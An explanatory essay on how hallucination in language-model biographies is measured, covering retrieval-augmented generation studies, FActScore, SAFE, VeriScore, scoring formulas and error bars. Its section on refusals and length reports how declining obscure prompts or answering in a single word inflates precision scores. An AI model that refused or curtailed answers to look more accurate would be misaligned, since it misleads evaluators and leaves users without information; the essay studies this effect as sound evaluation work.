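# Writing biographies with language models: hallucination with and without web search

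## The task and the question it tests

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue the text it is given. Language models write fluently on almost any subject, but some of what they write is false or unsupported by any source. Researchers call this hallucination when the text is otherwise well formed and plausible, so that readers can't spot the error from the text alone. One common way to measure hallucination is to give a model the name of a person or an event, ask for a short biography or summary, and check each sentence or claim against web pages.

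*Analysis of Plan-based Retrieval for Grounded Text Generation* (Godbole, Monath and colleagues, 2024) begins with a text of this kind, a bio of the American author Lorrie Moore written by the public demo of Falcon 180B. The Technology Innovation Institute (2023), a research centre in Abu Dhabi, released the model in September 2023. It is an old model by now, and its entry in the catalogue of the research group Epoch AI (*Falcon-180B*) lists it in 213th place out of 248.

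Falcon correctly listed three story collections by Moore (*Self-Help*, *Like Life*, *Birds of America*) and three of her novels (*Anagrams*, *Who Will Run the Frog Hospital?*, *A Gate at the Stairs*). It wrongly gave her birthplace as Glasgow, Kentucky, instead of Glens Falls, New York. It also said she earned her master's degree in fine arts at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, when she earned it at Cornell. Falcon also listed three prizes, each with a year, and Godbole and colleagues found mistakes in every one.

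Lorrie Moore has now won all three prizes that Falcon listed, but Falcon gave the wrong year for each. It dated her Rea Award for the Short Story to 2018. She won it in 2004, according to the Rea Award's *Lorrie Moore*, a biography that the prize's organisers prepared that year. Falcon dated her PEN/Malamud Award to 1994, but the list of winners in PEN/Faulkner's *The PEN/Bernard and Ann Malamud Award* has her under 2005. It dated her National Book Critics Circle award for fiction to 1990, but she had never won that award when the model came out. The National Book Critics Circle (2024) gave it to her in March 2024 for her novel *I Am Homeless if This Is Not My Home*. A checker in 2023 would therefore have rejected the whole claim about this award, not just the date as a checker would today.

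### What goes in and what comes out

The model is given a person's name and writes a biography of one or more paragraphs. If several people could share the name, a word or two in brackets identifies the person, as in "Gerhard Fischer (inventor)" or "Ronaldo (Brazilian footballer)". The model can also be given the name of an event, in which case it writes a summary. In the simplest version of the task, Godbole and colleagues' whole instruction is "Write a fluent, clear paragraph about", followed by the name.

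There is no reference biography for the model to match. Many different paragraphs about Lorrie Moore would be good, and one that starts with her teaching is no worse than one that starts with her birth. Godbole and colleagues therefore check whether a source supports each sentence. A biography that left out every prize Moore won would not score lower for the omission, so cautious or very short texts have an advantage that a reader might not think they deserve.

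The prompt comes from *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which asked models "Tell me a bio of" one person after another and checked the answers against Wikipedia. Checking whether an identified source supports a sentence comes from research on attribution, particularly *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). Both are still in use. For example, *Only Say What You Know* (2026) takes its biography questions from the *FActScore* set.

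Godbole and colleagues chose biographies because they wanted a task that forces a model to gather knowledge. A request for a biography supplies only a name, unlike a request to summarize an article, which comes with most of the facts. Min and colleagues had further reasons. Statements in a biography tend to be specific and objective, and people vary in nationality, profession and fame, so a researcher can compare results for famous and obscure people without changing the task. Wikipedia also covers people fairly well and seldom contradicts itself about them, which makes it practical to check the statements.

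Biographies are also dense with factual claims. Min and colleagues split the biographies that three systems wrote into atomic claims, statements that carry one piece of information each, and counted on average between 26 and 41 per biography. The texts ran to between 110 and 155 words, or about one claim for every four words. Falcon's first sentence about Moore gives her nationality, profession and year of birth correctly but gets her birthplace wrong. A reader who knew that Moore is an American writer would find half of the sentence confirmed and would have little reason to doubt that she was born in Kentucky.

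Some claims in a biography are harder to check. Falcon's text ends with the remark that people often describe Moore's style as sharp, funny and introspective, and it is hard to think of evidence that would refute this.

### Where the facts can come from

Falcon could draw facts about Moore from two sources, its parameters and its context. The parameters are the 180 billion numbers adjusted during training, and what a model can state from these alone is its parametric knowledge. Nobody can look up a birthplace in the parameters, so this knowledge shows only in what the model writes. The context is the text the model has in front of it as it writes, which includes the request and any added documents. The request for Moore's biography gave only her name and occupation, so everything else in the biography, right or wrong, came from the parameters.

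Godbole and colleagues compare three ways of writing, which differ in how much they add to the model's context. In direct generation (No Retrieval in the paper), the model receives the name and an instruction, and writes using only what it learned in training. In single-search generation (One-Retrieval), a program runs one web search on the name and pastes the titles and extracts of the results into the context. This is the simplest form of retrieval-augmented generation. In planned retrieval (Plan-based Retrieval), the model first outlines the text and turns the outline into questions. A program then searches the web for each question before the model writes.

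These searches are meant to raise context completeness, the extent to which the context contains the facts the requested text needs. For example, a search for "Lorrie Moore" might return her birthplace but nothing about her degrees, which a search for where she studied is more likely to find.

### False, unsupported and attributed

An invented example helps distinguish several kinds of problem a checker can find in a sentence. Suppose that the marine biologist Clara Venn was born in Lisbon and joined her institute in 1998. The only web page about her, a staff profile, gives the correct birthplace but, because of a typing error, gives 1989 as the year she joined.

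"Venn comes from Porto" is false, and the profile contradicts it. "Venn plays the cello" is unsupported. It may be true, but the profile contains nothing about it. "Venn joined the institute in 1989" is false but attributed, because an identified source fully supports it.

If a checker asks only whether the evidence supports a sentence, it marks both Porto and the cello as unsupported and accepts the wrong year. An unsupported rate, the share of sentences or claims for which the checker finds no support, can therefore include true statements and miss false ones. In the Moore biography, for example, Falcon wrote that she graduated from St. Lawrence University in 1978. The Rea Award biography confirms the university but gives no year of graduation, so a checker with only that page would have to mark the date as unsupported, true or not. The rate also depends on which pages the checker searches.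 *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), which still uses the "Tell me a bio of" prompt, reports that many claims with support somewhere on the web have none in the subject's Wikipedia article.

Attribution has an exact meaning in this literature. Rashkin and colleagues call a sentence attributable to a source if a hearer would agree with the statement "According to [source], [sentence]". The source need not contain the sentence. In their example, a page gives George Harrison's date of birth, in February 1943, and the release date of his first solo album, in November 1968. The page supports the statement that he was 25 when the album came out, though it doesn't give his age. The sentence "He was 25 years old" is not attributable on its own, because nobody can judge it without knowing who "he" is and what time the sentence refers to. Most sentences in a biography start with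 "he" or "she", so a checker has to replace the pronoun with the name before checking them.

Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source to other measures, so a false claim can pass theirs if a source supports it. When Moore won her 2024 prize, she told the audience, "I've never won a book award before!", according to Publishers Weekly's *The 2024 National Book Critics Circle Award Winners* (2024). A biographer could write that Moore had won no book award before 2024 and cite her own words in a respectable trade magazine. But twenty years earlier, the organisers of the Rea Award had listed among her honours the Irish Times International Prize for Fiction, which she won for *Birds of America*. She may have been joking, or have forgotten.

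Because sources conflict, Min and colleagues think it is more sensible to ask whether a source that users trust supports a statement than whether the statement is true. Godbole and colleagues define hallucination as coherent-seeming text that contradicts established knowledge. This definition concerns falsehood, but they measure whether a source supports each sentence, and they acknowledge that this differs from objective truth.

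Two later papers argue for sharper definitions. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) label every claim true, false or unknown relative to a stated body of reference facts. They count a text as hallucinated only if at least one of its claims is false. The claim about Venn's cello would be unknown, so it would not count. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) separate hallucination from factual error. They say a model hallucinates when it departs from its training data or its context, whether or not what it writes is true. If a model whose training data ended in 2023 writes today that Moore has never won the Critics Circle award, it is out of date but not hallucinating. It would be hallucinating if it described a bookshop that never existed. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, would call the out-of-date claim false, and so a hallucination, if the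 reference facts were those of the world today. A hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing which of these definitions the researchers used.

### The hypothesis

Godbole and colleagues propose that language models hallucinate when a prompt requires facts that are neither in the model's memory nor in the context. They therefore suggest that adding specific and comprehensive facts to the context should make the model invent less.

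Falcon was asked for a bio of Moore, which did not strictly require her birthplace or the year she won the Rea Award. But biographies of writers nearly always contain a birthplace, an education and some prizes, so a model that has learned from thousands of them will tend to start a sentence that needs a place name at the end. If the model has no record that Moore was born in Glens Falls, it has to name some other town or leave the sentence out, as a human biographer with a gap in the notes would probably do. The missing fact explains why the model cannot write the truth, but not quite why it writes a falsehood when it could have moved on to the next topic. Bang and colleagues hold that a model should ideally recognise where its knowledge ends and abstain, that is, decline to give the information.

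Inventions may become rarer because the context supplies the missing facts or because the model has become more willing to leave gaps, which complicates any test of the hypothesis. Godbole and colleagues add search results to the context and also tell the model to use only the facts given there, so both could contribute.

Bang and colleagues list missing knowledge as one of several sources of hallucination, along with contradictory or noisy data and faults in the model itself, which can come from its architecture, its training or the way it picks each word. If those other sources matter much, a model with every necessary fact in its context will still get some of them wrong. Godbole and colleagues treat the precise causes of hallucination as outside the scope of their work.

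The Moore biography fits the hypothesis, but it fits at least one of the rivals equally well. Falcon had clearly learned a good deal about her, including six books, a college and a year of birth. Even the wrong university is connected with her, because she taught at the University of Wisconsin from 1984 to 2013. The text would be the same whether the model had no record of Cornell and filled the gap with the nearest university it had, or had Cornell in its parameters but failed to use that knowledge.

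An experimenter can read and change the context, but it is much harder to establish what a model has memorised. Godbole and colleagues use how widely the subject is documented as a proxy for this. They expect a model to have memorised more about a person with a Wikipedia page than about a conference committee member without one, and more about an old event than about one that took place after the model's training ended.

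## Choosing the people and events, and how many

If models invent facts because they lack the real ones, they should invent more about people and events that appear rarely or never in their training data, and search results should help most there. A test therefore needs both obscure and famous subjects. It needs obscure ones because a model might do so well on famous people from memory that a search could add little, and famous ones to show whether models also invent facts about subjects that their training data covers well.

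How often a fact appears in the training text strongly predicts whether a model can recall it, according to *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025). The kind of error also varies with the subject's popularity. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) sorted the answers of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, by the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. For the least-viewed subjects, 94% of the answers were errors unconnected with anything the model had learned about the subject, and only 1% were errors that drew on a real association. For the most-viewed subjects, these shares were 34% and 14%. Falcon's mistake about Moore's degree looks like the second kind, because the model named the university where she later taught. Such errors would be very rare in a study confined to obscure people.

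### The four lists

Godbole and colleagues compiled two lists of people and two of events. The first has 106 researchers who served on the boards or committees of four academic bodies and meetings, among them the machine-learning conference NeurIPS and the American Comparative Literature Association. Most have no Wikipedia page, but the web has enough information about them for a biography. The second has 81 people with Wikipedia pages, taken from Min and colleagues' list for *FActScore*. The third has 233 older events, also with Wikipedia pages, from a dataset for training programs to recognise when two texts describe the same event. The last has 52 news events that began in August 2023, after the tested models had finished training.

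The results from memory alone were in the expected order. With text-unicorn-001, the larger of the two Google models tested, the average supported share per text was 18% for the people with Wikipedia pages and 8% for the researchers, and 26% for the older events and 13% for the recent ones.

In these lists, rarity varies only among the people and recency only among the events. The researchers differ from the other people in profession as well as fame. Their biographies consist mostly of degrees, posts and research topics, which may be easier or harder to get right than a footballer's clubs and goals, so fame may not explain the whole gap.

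### Keeping a recent list recent

The August 2023 list soon went out of date, because it can't test what a model does when the facts are missing from memory if the model's training text covers the events. *WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024), a test built on subjects that chatbot users had asked about, lists the training cutoffs of eleven models without web access, and seven of them fall after that month. GPT-4o, for example, had a cutoff of October 2023, so its training text could include two months of reporting on these events.

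A rule for choosing events is easier to renew than a fixed list of them. Researchers could take the events that Wikipedia's current-events pages record for the first full month after the latest cutoff among their models, and wait a few weeks for more coverage to appear on the web. They would then also have to run the older models on the new list, because one month's events may be harder to write about than another's.

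The expired list can still help show whether added training text reduces hallucination. If models trained after August 2023 invent less about those 52 events than earlier models do, the added text may be the reason. But newer models also tend to be better in general, so to suggest this, the improvement would have to be larger than the one on the 233 older events.

### Sampling people by rarity

Min and colleagues chose people of varying fame to see how scores change with it. They drew 183 people from Wikidata, all with Wikipedia pages. For each person, they counted mentions in Wikipedia and views of the person's page, then kept the larger count because a failure to match a name could make either one too low. They used this count to sort people into five bands, from "very rare" (below 100) to "very frequent" (100,000 or more). They then divided each band into four regions of citizenship and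 sampled evenly across the resulting 20 categories, with about nine people in each.

The share of ChatGPT's claims that were supported fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. Its overall score of 58% therefore depends on the mix of well-known and obscure people the researchers chose, and real users probably ask about a different mix.

If Godbole and colleagues' selection of 81 people kept the even spread of the original sample, about two in five of them would be rare or very rare by Min and colleagues' count, although Godbole and colleagues place the list near the well-documented end. Their examples range from the footballer Ronaldo to Gerhard Fischer, who sold metal detectors.

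### Stand-ins for rarity

The hypothesis depends on how often the subject appeared in a model's training text, but few developers publish that text, so researchers use stand-ins. The crudest is whether the subject has a Wikipedia page. Everyone in the *FActScore* sample has one, so this measure can't explain the fall from 80% to 16% within that sample.

Page views are a finer measure. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) compared them with the number of times each person is mentioned in the training text of the OLMo models, which is possible because that text is public. The study took the 200 most-mentioned and 200 least-mentioned people from a sample of 5,000. It counted page views only up to the training cutoff, since a person can become famous later. Across all 400 people, the rank correlation between mentions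 and page views was 0.82, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Among the 200 least-mentioned people, it was 0.003.

The overall correlation is high largely because of the gap between the two groups. Ranking every well-known person above every obscure one, with a random order inside each group, would already give a correlation of 0.75. Page views can therefore separate well-known people from obscure ones, but they seem nearly useless for ranking the obscure ones.

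Different counts are also not interchangeable. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) reports a correlation of only about 0.34 between page views and mentions in Wikipedia text, the two kinds of count that *FActScore* combines. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that the number of training passages containing both the subject and the answer is a better guide than page views, but this count, too, requires the training text.

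For subjects without a Wikipedia page, Zhao and colleagues used the perplexity of the name to estimate rarity. Perplexity is higher when a language model assigns the name a lower probability. This method needs no outside data, but it measures how unusual the name is, not how well known the person is. An obscure John Smith would look common, and a celebrity with an unusual name might look rare.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found that models can recognise one researcher and not another with a similar citation record, so citation counts are an imperfect measure of how obscure an academic is to a model. Li also left out machine-learning researchers because their work is so prominent in training text. The NeurIPS organisers on the researcher list may therefore be less obscure to a model than their lack of a Wikipedia page suggests.

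Even a perfect count would not show which facts a model lacks. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compared facts from the most-visited and least-visited fifths of Wikipedia pages in 13 models. In ten of them, the two groups differed much more in how often the model could recall a stored fact than in how often it had stored the fact. Errors about obscure people may therefore often be failures of recall, as Falcon's about Cornell may have been. That would weaken a hypothesis that attributes such errors to missing knowledge.

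### Names to leave out

Shared names make a biography hard to check. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o remove names with more than one meaning, and Li dropped researchers with common names, including two-character Chinese ones. Godbole and colleagues kept such names, with the identifying words in brackets. Excluding shared names makes checking easier, but it hides errors that come from confusing people with the same name, and it removes more people from some countries than from others. It seems better to keep shared names and report their scores separately.

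Zhao and colleagues also dropped subjects for whom the search yielded no usable web page. This is understandable because a checker would have nothing to check against. But the hypothesis predicts the most invention for these subjects, since the model has the least context about them.

### How many subjects are enough

With one web search per event, text-unicorn-001 got a strict score of 67% on the 52 news events, which means that every sentence found support in 67% of the summaries. Another 52 events would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool and estimates how much the score would vary from draw to draw. If each text either passes or fails, the standard error is

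√(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of texts that pass and n is the number of subjects. Here this gives √(0.67 × 0.33 / 52) = 0.065, or 6.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the score is 67% plus or minus about 13 points. The same score on the other lists would be more precise:

| List | Subjects | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) |
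|---|---|---|---|
| News events | 52 | 6.5 | ±12.8 |
| People with Wikipedia pages | 81 | 5.2 | ±10.2 |
| Researchers | 106 | 4.6 | ±9.0 |
| Older events | 233 | 3.1 | ±6.0 |

Halving the interval requires four times as many subjects, and an interval of ±5 points would require about 340. The formula also assumes that subjects are drawn at random, so it doesn't account for the possibility that August 2023 was an unusual month for news, or that four academic committees are unlike the rest of academia.

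Scores that give partial credit vary less. Min and colleagues repeatedly drew random subsets of 40, 100 or 200 people from a further list of 500, and scored the biographies by the share of claims supported. The ranking of the 12 models and the human authors stayed the same in most cases.

Godbole and colleagues averaged every score over three runs. The three summaries of each news event share whatever makes that event easy or hard, so the 156 summaries of 52 events can't be treated as independent. Doing so would put the standard error at 3.8 points, which is too low. Averaging over runs reduces the variation from the model's choice of words, but not the variation from which events were selected. In an example of Miller's, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, using three answers per question instead of one would cut the variance by four-ninths,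 and no number of answers could cut it by more than two-thirds. If the news events were like that, the standard error would be a little under 5 points, so ±13 is a conservative margin.

Sentences from the same biography are not independent either, which affects the standard error of a score that pools all the sentences. For a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. Reported errors are often too small, by 40 to 60% in typical evaluations, according to work by Messing cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

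### Comparing methods on the same subjects

The hypothesis depends on differences between methods more than on any single score. Version B of planned retrieval got a strict score of 83% on the news events, about 15 points above the single search. If the two methods had written about different events, the standard error of that difference would be √(6.5² + 5.2²), or about 8.3 points. The 95% interval would run from −1 to 32 points, so the whole difference could have been due to chance.

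In fact both methods wrote about the same 52 events, and an event with little coverage is probably hard for both. A paired comparison takes the difference event by event, so that much of the shared difficulty cancels out. The standard error becomes

√(a² + b² − 2rab)

where a and b are the two standard errors and r is the correlation between the two methods' scores. With r at 0.5, it falls to 6.0 points and the interval runs from about 4 to 27, which excludes zero. Godbole and colleagues report averages, which are not enough to calculate r, so the true interval remains unknown.

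They also made many comparisons. Comparing five ways of writing in pairs, for each of two models and four lists, gives 80 possible comparisons. If no method were better than any other, testing each pair at the usual 5% level would still find about four significant differences. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, argues that rankings of several systems need a correction for multiple comparisons as well as pairing.

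### Combining cheap and costly judges

More subjects mean more checking, and reliable judges are expensive. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) combines a few expensive verdicts with many cheap ones to get a more precise estimate from the same budget. Suppose an expensive judge and a cheap judge both check the same 250 items, and the cheap one accepts 6 percentage points more of them. The cheap judge then checks another 5,000 items alone and accepts 80%. The estimated acceptance rate is 80 minus 6, or 74%. The 5,000 items reduce the sampling error, and the 250 shared items correct for the cheap judge's bias.

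When there are several cheap judges at different prices, the method uses the shared batch to estimate how closely the judges' verdicts vary together. It then calculates how many verdicts to buy from each judge or combination of judges, and how to weight them, so that the estimate varies as little as possible for a given budget.

One test used biographies of 524 computer scientists written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Judges compared each biography with known facts about the person, one fact at a time. The judge that was costly to run took a majority vote of five verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same model that wrote the biographies. The cheap judges were small groups of copies of a lighter model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which debated for one or two rounds before another copy gave the verdict. One biography said Richard Hamming joined Bell Labs in 1945, while the recorded fact gave 1946, and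 the costly judge called the two inconsistent. This check would miss an invented detail that none of the recorded facts covered.

In simulations with 250 shared items, the combined estimate had a lower mean squared error at every budget than the costly verdicts alone or any simpler way of adding the cheap ones. The possible gain depends on how well the judges agree. If cheap verdicts cost almost nothing and had a correlation of 0.8 with the costly ones, the interval would shrink by 40%. With 250 items, half of which pass, it would shrink from ±6.2 to ±3.7 points. At large budgets, the 95% intervals were slightly too narrow and contained the target about 94% of the time.

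That target is the score the costly judge would give if it checked everything, so the method keeps any mistakes that judge makes. The method would also have helped little with the 52 news events, because Godbole and colleagues already had an automatic checker for every sentence and needed more events.

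## Scoring a text against web sources

The automatic checker that Godbole and colleagues ran on every sentence works in four steps, as most such checkers do. It splits the text into sentences or claims, finds evidence for each one, checks whether the evidence supports it, and combines the results into a score. Researchers carry out each step differently, and this can affect which model or method scores best.

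### Checking sentence by sentence

Godbole and colleagues split each text into sentences. If the model wrote from search results, the evidence is the snippets the program placed in its context and, in version B of planned retrieval, short answers to the planned questions. Texts written from memory have no such evidence, so the checker compares them with the snippets from one search on the subject's name. If those snippets omit a correct statement, it counts as unsupported. Texts from planned retrieval have an advantage because they come with more passages that might support them. This advantage seems small, since the strict score rose by only two points when Godbole and colleagues checked the single-search summaries of news events against the larger set of passages.

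*RARR* (2022), which describes a method for correcting model-written text, also treats each sentence as one claim, because linguists have not agreed on what a single claim is. To deal with pronouns, it first has a language model rewrite each sentence so that the sentence makes sense on its own.

The verdicts in the central study come from AutoAIS, a language model with 11 billion parameters. AIS stands for "Attributable to Identified Sources", a standard defined by Rashkin and colleagues. AutoAIS tests for entailment, meaning whether the passage (the premise) supports the sentence (the hypothesis), and outputs 1 for support or 0 for no support. *Attributed Question Answering* (2022) uses the probability of a 1 as the score and counts 0.5 or more as support.

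AutoAIS should reject even a true sentence about Lorrie Moore's degree from Cornell if the snippet it is given contains only her birthplace. *TRUE* (2022), the paper behind the model, deliberately excludes outside knowledge from the judgement, on the grounds that people disagree more about what is true in the world than about what a passage contains.

One supporting passage is enough. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, write the rule for a document cut into K passages as

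support(sentence) = max over k of support(passage k, sentence)

where each verdict is 0 or 1. Suppose one snippet gives Moore's birthplace and another gives her degree. A sentence that combines the two facts can fail, because neither snippet supports all of it.

### Strict, macro and micro scores

Suppose there are N texts, and text i has nᵢ sentences, of which sᵢ have support. The three scores are

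strict = (number of texts with sᵢ = nᵢ) / N

macro = (1/N) × Σ (sᵢ / nᵢ)

micro = Σ sᵢ / Σ nᵢ

If three texts have 5 of 5, 3 of 4 and 6 of 10 sentences supported, the strict score is 1/3, or 33.3%, because only the first text is fully supported. The macro score is the average of 100%, 75% and 60%, which is 78.3%. The micro score pools the sentences, giving 14/19, or 73.7%.

The micro score is lower here because the longest text has the smallest supported share and contains more than half of the sentences. Macro and micro scores differ only if the supported share varies with length. When text-unicorn-001 summarised the news events from memory, its macro score was 12.7% and its micro score was 9.9%, so its longer summaries tended to have smaller supported shares.

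The strict score suits readers who need every sentence to be supported. However, it gives a text with one unsupported sentence in ten the same score as a text that is entirely invented.

### Measuring how much the model copied

Godbole and colleagues also report ROUGE precision, the share of a text's wording that appears in its sources. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both, with gaps allowed.

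These measures show how much of a biography's wording matches a source, not whether the source supports its claims. If a source says "Venn taught Ruiz in Lisbon" and a biography says "Ruiz taught Venn in Lisbon", ROUGE-1 precision is 100% even though the biography is wrong. ROUGE-2 precision is 25%, because only one of the biography's four word pairs, "in Lisbon", appears in the source, and ROUGE-L precision is 60%. AutoAIS was trained on similar cases. According to *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation* (2024), its training data includes PAWS, a dataset of sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning.

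A text can share many words with a source without copying it. The biographies of researchers that text-unicorn-001 wrote from memory shared 55% of their words with the snippets, but only 16% of their word pairs. ROUGE-2, which measures shared word pairs, is therefore a more useful sign of copying than single-word overlap.

### Checking claim by claim

Min and colleagues consider a sentence too coarse a unit for scoring. ChatGPT's biographies averaged 4.4 pieces of information per sentence, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Falcon's first sentence about Moore gets the birthplace wrong, so a sentence-level checker scores it zero, while a claim-level checker gives it three out of four.

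*FActScore* is the share of a text's atomic claims that a chosen source supports. In the automatic version, a language model splits the biography into claims, a program retrieves passages from the subject's Wikipedia article for each claim, and a second model judges the claim true or false. Every claim has the same weight, so a wrong middle name lowers the score as much as an invented prize.

Checking claims against one fixed article is easy and repeatable, but it misses support found elsewhere. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025; not the Zhao of *WildHallucinations*) gives the example of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, which mentions that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. The film's Wikipedia article confirms this but Flaherty's does not, so *FActScore* counts the claim as unsupported. A claim can also lose necessary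 context when a model separates it from the surrounding text. For example, "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford" can't be checked without knowing which film it refers to.

SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, addresses both problems. It rewrites each claim to stand alone, drops those it judges irrelevant to the request, and searches Google for the rest, with five queries per claim by default. A language model then decides whether the results support each claim. This takes about 28 minutes and costs $0.49 per text, according to Zhao and colleagues. To reduce costs, *FactAlign* (2024) searched Wikipedia instead of Google. Its counts still correlated with SAFE's, at 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported claims.

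Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) object in *VERISCORE* that *FActScore* and SAFE extract every claim in a text, including opinions and trivia. From one sentence about Napoleon's house on Saint Helena, SAFE extracted the claims that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. Each claim is scored separately, so the same sentence can raise or lower the text's score several times.

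VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, each describing one event or state with the details needed to identify it. The extracting model reads each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can replace "she" with a name without SAFE's separate rewriting step. VeriScore uses each claim as a search query, and a model judges the claim against the titles and snippets of up to ten results. Annotators who compared the two methods' lists of claims preferred VeriScore's 93% of the time.

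VeriScore labels each claim as either supported or unsupported. Song and colleagues chose these two verdicts after people checked 320 claims from several kinds of text against search results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted fewer than 3%, and were inconclusive for the rest. Only about one in sixteen of the unsupported claims was contradicted, although many of the inconclusive ones may also have been false.

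### Counting what the text includes

Precision doesn't measure what a text leaves out. Min and colleagues give the example of an accurate text about Mary I of England that never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen.

SAFE and VeriScore therefore combine precision with a simple form of recall. If a text makes T claims, of which S have support, and K is the number of supported claims expected of a full answer, then

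P = S / T

R = min(1, S / K)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

with F1@K set to zero when S is zero. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either of them is low.

Compare a biography with 5 claims, all supported, and one with 20 claims, 18 of them supported:

| Supported claims | Precision | Recall at K = 20 | F1@20 | F1@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 25% | 40% | 100% |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 95% |

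The short biography wins on precision and loses badly on F1@20. If five facts are all that anyone expects, it wins again.

The choice of K therefore matters, but it has no standard value. Song and colleagues use the median number of claims that the tested models make, which was 26 for biographies. *Only Say What You Know* uses the median number of supported claims, and *FactAlign* sets K at 100. Bang and colleagues cite results from Wei and colleagues' own test in which GPT-4 Turbo scores 95.0 at K = 64 and 66.4 at K = 178. A median also depends on which models are tested. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reports that changing the set of models can shift F1@K by more than 10 points for the same texts, so it fixes K at 20 for biographies.

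This kind of recall counts supported claims without weighting them by importance, though some later measures do weight them. Five supported claims about Moore's prizes add as much as five about the titles of her courses. Supported claims irrelevant to the request also count. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, removing them lowered precision on biographies by 4 to 7 points for the models that answered at length.

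### What refusing does to a score

*FActScore* averages only over the prompts that a model answers. Suppose a model scores 80% on well-known people and 16% on obscure ones, as ChatGPT did for the most and least known groups in Min and colleagues' study. It would average 48% on an equal mix of the two. If it declined every prompt about an obscure person, its score would rise to 80%, even though its biographies of well-known people would be no more accurate than before.

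In the published results, which exclude refusals, ChatGPT scored 58.3% and InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 42.5%. But ChatGPT answered only 86% of the prompts, while InstructGPT answered nearly all of them. If every refusal counts as zero, the scores become 50.0% and 42.3%, and ChatGPT's lead shrinks from 16 points to 8.

Counting refusals as zero is not obviously fairer, because it gives "I don't know" the same score as a page of invented claims. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate and the number of claims per text next to the score, which seems better. Readers can then see whether a model's high precision reflects more knowledge or just more refusals and fewer claims.

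Very short answers cause a similar problem. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* tested FAITH, a training method meant to make models more factual, and found that it taught a model to answer in a sentence or a single word. On biographies, this model had the highest precision of the six tested, 37%, but the lowest F1@K. Its texts contained an average of 0.4 supported claims. On a second set of prompts, its precision was 10% when answers without claims counted as zero and 78% when those answers were excluded.

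### What length does to a score

Every added sentence is another chance to fail the strict test. If each sentence independently had a 95% chance of being supported, 77% of five-sentence texts would pass, but only 60% of ten-sentence texts would.

Godbole and colleagues point out this problem, and their results show it. With text-bison-001, the smaller of their two Google models, version B of planned retrieval produced texts a third to a half longer than those from a single search. Its macro score was higher on all four lists, by 1.6 to 7.3 points, but its strict score rose by less than 3 points on three lists and fell by 1.6 on the fourth. The strict scores alone would suggest that version B hardly helped this model, even though a larger share of each text had support.

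F1@K has the opposite bias and favors longer texts, because more supported claims bring a text closer to K. Song and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-3.5 across six kinds of task. One wrote about 9 sentences per answer and averaged 43.5, while the other wrote about 16 and averaged 56.0. They attributed the gap to the first version's shorter answers.

Precision also falls as the requested text gets longer. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of the 183 people in the *FActScore* set, varying only the requested length, from 100 to 500 words. They first checked each claim against a Wikipedia page, then ran one Google search for each claim that the page did not support. Precision was 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For 140 topics other than people, such as the Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

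Although the drop is only four points, the 500-word biography contains more than eight times as many unsupported claims as the 100-word one if the number of claims grows in proportion to length. On the same assumption, about 89.5% of the claims in the extra 400 words would still be supported, so GPT-4o had not run out of supported facts to include.

Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations for the decline. One was that errors lead to more errors, which Min and colleagues had suspected after finding that the later parts of biographies were less accurate. An unsupported claim did make the next claim slightly more likely to be unsupported, with a correlation of about 0.1, but it had no clear effect on claims after that. They also planted errors in the first sentence, for example by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth, and had the model continue. Precision in the rest of the text was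 91.2%, compared with 90.8% after the original sentence.

A model might also become less accurate simply because more text precedes what it is writing. The researchers tested this by asking for a 200-word section on the person's career after early-life sections of increasing length. The precision of the career section fell only from 92.5% when the early-life section was 100 words long to 92.3% when it was about 400.

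They favour the explanation that the model uses its most reliable facts first and then falls back on less certain ones, which they call facts exhaustion. To test this, they asked for 400 words on early life and, separately, 400 on career. For comparison, they asked twice for a biography with 200 words on each topic, once in each order. Both sets have the same number of words on each topic, but in the second set no answer goes beyond 200 words on a topic. Precision was 86.0% in the first set and 88.3% in the second. When personal life replaced career, it was 82.5% and 85.4%.

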